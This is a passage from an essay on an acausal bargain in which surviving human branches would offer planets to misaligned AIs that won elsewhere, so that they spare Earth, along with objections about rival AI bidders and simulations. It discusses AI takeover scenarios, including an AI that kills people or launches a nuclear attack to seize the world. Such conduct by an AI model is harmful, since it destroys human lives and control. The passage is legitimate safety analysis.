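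More distant survivors could also contribute to saving us, such as people in branches that separated from ours 200 years ago, or even aliens. Soares replies that survivors who separated from us recently might care about us in particular, but there may be hardly any of them, while those from further back are more numerous but have many more doomed populations to save. Matolcsi answers that only the ratio of surviving to doomed worlds matters. That is right if the survivors are willing to help everyone, but not if each wants to save only people very like them.

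If alignment is equally hard in every branch, there may be no survivors to offer the AIs anything. The title of a May 2025 post that links to Matolcsi's asks whether civilisations should randomise if one survivor can rescue others. The bargain gives them a new reason to do so. In the earlier example, exactly one of two safety strategies works. If everyone adopts the same one, all the branches survive or fail together, and if they fail, nobody is left to rescue them. If a quantum measurement splits the branches evenly between the strategies, half of them by weight are certain to survive, and the survivors could rescue the people in the other half by giving the AIs a little over one planet each time. So even someone who only maximises expected value, and previously had no reason to split the timeline, would now have one, provided that the AIs accept the offer.

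### Unknown goals and rival offers

The survivors don't know what the AIs in other branches want, which may be paperclips or giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi replies that the survivors can estimate how common each goal is and divide the planets they give away accordingly. Suppose paperclippers and obelisk-builders each win in 0.4 of the weight, the survivors hold the remaining 0.2, and they set aside five planets for each goal. A paperclipper gives up one planet in 0.4 of the weight (0.4 × 1 = 0.4) and receives five in 0.2 of the weight (0.2 × 5 = 1), which is the same ratio as before.

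This works only if the estimates are fairly accurate. Soares doubts that they would be, because imagining plausible AIs is much easier than working out which ones arise with significant weight. He compares the problem to reconstructing the state of a gas that was once squeezed into a corner of a box. It is easy to describe an arrangement of molecules that looks right today, but extremely hard to find one that would return to that corner if time ran in reverse. If only a thousandth of the resources the survivors give up goes to goals that real AIs have, they must give up a thousand times as much to provide the same benefit. An AI might also recognise that it is not the sort of AI the survivors would have guessed, and conclude that its world is real.

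Other bidders will also make offers to the paperclipper. Soares imagines an AI in another doomed branch that offers to make paperclips on its last two planets if the paperclipper will make staples on one. If the paperclipper can trade each of its planets for two planets' worth of paperclips, sparing the Earth means giving up two planets' worth instead of one, and the smallest offer it would accept in the first example rises from four to eight.

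Lucius Bushnaq, a commenter on Matolcsi's post, pointed out that a victorious AI could also run simulations, ones that reward young AIs for ignoring humans. If the AI wins in most of the branch weight, it has far more resources for simulations than the surviving humans do. Matolcsi answered that the reward takes up most of the resources, and that an AI which values a planet only as raw material wouldn't give ten planets to keep one. But Bushnaq suspected that simulations make no difference, and that humans can expect a share of the universe roughly in proportion to their chance of winning. He saw no reason why that share should give humans a billion years of survival rather than just one year.

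### Whether the survivors would pay

The survivors will already be safe by the time they have to keep their side of the bargain. Impartial people who believe in many-worlds would still have some reason to keep it, just as they would have some reason to give Omega $100 when asked. But Matolcsi worries that after a million years of safety he will have become a total utilitarian who no longer thinks the trade is worthwhile, so he wants to commit himself now.

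Wei Dai replied that nothing we do today could bind our future selves. A child might promise to spend all the money he ever earns on comics and action figures, but as an adult he would ignore the promise. Matolcsi thinks the adult might well keep a promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his money on them. Dai objected that a hundred-millionth matters little to people today because extra money soon stops being very useful to them, but it would matter more to future utilitarians who could turn every additional planet into happy lives.

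Another commenter suggested that the AI would give the promise a 50% chance. By itself, this raises the minimum offer from four planets to eight, so an offer of ten is still enough. But if the rival bidder has already doubled the minimum, it becomes 16, and ten is too few. The survivors could offer more, but each further doubt would multiply the minimum again.

Promising may also be unwise. One commenter advised Matolcsi to commit only to thinking carefully about the scheme later, because acausal trade could turn out to be dangerous. Matolcsi agreed that he shouldn't commit unconditionally while nobody knows how to deal with blackmail, and suggested promising to follow through unless serious new drawbacks emerged.

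### What the payers would be buying

Even if someone pays, we might not get the future we want. Soares thinks the most likely buyers are aliens, who might buy stored copies of human minds from the AI, out of kindness or for their own purposes, and might change us to suit their tastes. He thinks this describes the hope better than "we can trick the AI into sparing us".

Matolcsi proposes modest terms. He would give the AI the full ten planets if it left people alone, and less for each person it killed while taking over. He would still give it two if it permanently left some of the population alive and free, or if it killed everyone but ran copies of their minds that were conscious in much the same way. He admits that such deductions would hardly restrain an AI in a hurry. Losing a few planets would not stop it from launching a nuclear attack on the United States if that made it more likely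 to take over the world.

### Safety work now

Matolcsi doesn't think his plan is a substitute for preventing an AI takeover. Even if it works perfectly, humanity keeps the Earth and loses everything else it could have reached. The plan also depends on safety work, because only branches where alignment succeeds can give planets in return. Raising the weight of those branches from 0.2 to 0.3 would lower the minimum they must give from four planets to about 2.3.

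How much the plan should reduce someone's concern about safety depends on what she values. If a good future scores 100 and extinction scores 0, a project that moves 0.01 of the weight from bad branches to good ones is worth 0.01 × 100 = 1 without any bargain. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might score a spared Earth as 80. If the bargain were certain to work, the project would be worth only 0.01 × (100 − 80) = 0.2 to her. But if her credence in the bargain is 0.1, a bad branch is worth 8 on average, and the project is still worth 0.92. For someone who cares mainly about the far future and scores a spared Earth as 1, the project is worth at least 0.99 however likely the bargain is to work.

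A credence of 0.1 in the bargain seems high, given how many separate things have to go right. Soares compares mentioning the bargain in every warning about AI to telling people to wear a seatbelt "unless" they are immortal in some exotic sense. But Matolcsi fairly objects to people who warn parents that AI will almost certainly kill their children, then reject the plan because the planets could produce more value in other ways. If the children's lives are what matters, giving up a few planets to save them is a small sacrifice.

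Oesterheld prefers to make sure that an AI reasons well about decision theory, so that it can work out for itself whether to cooperate with anyone. We could instead try to give it the combined values of superrational agents everywhere, but if his argument is mistaken, this would be much worse than giving it our own values. Under his approach, designers would still have to give the AI good values to begin with, because it would represent those values in any compromise.
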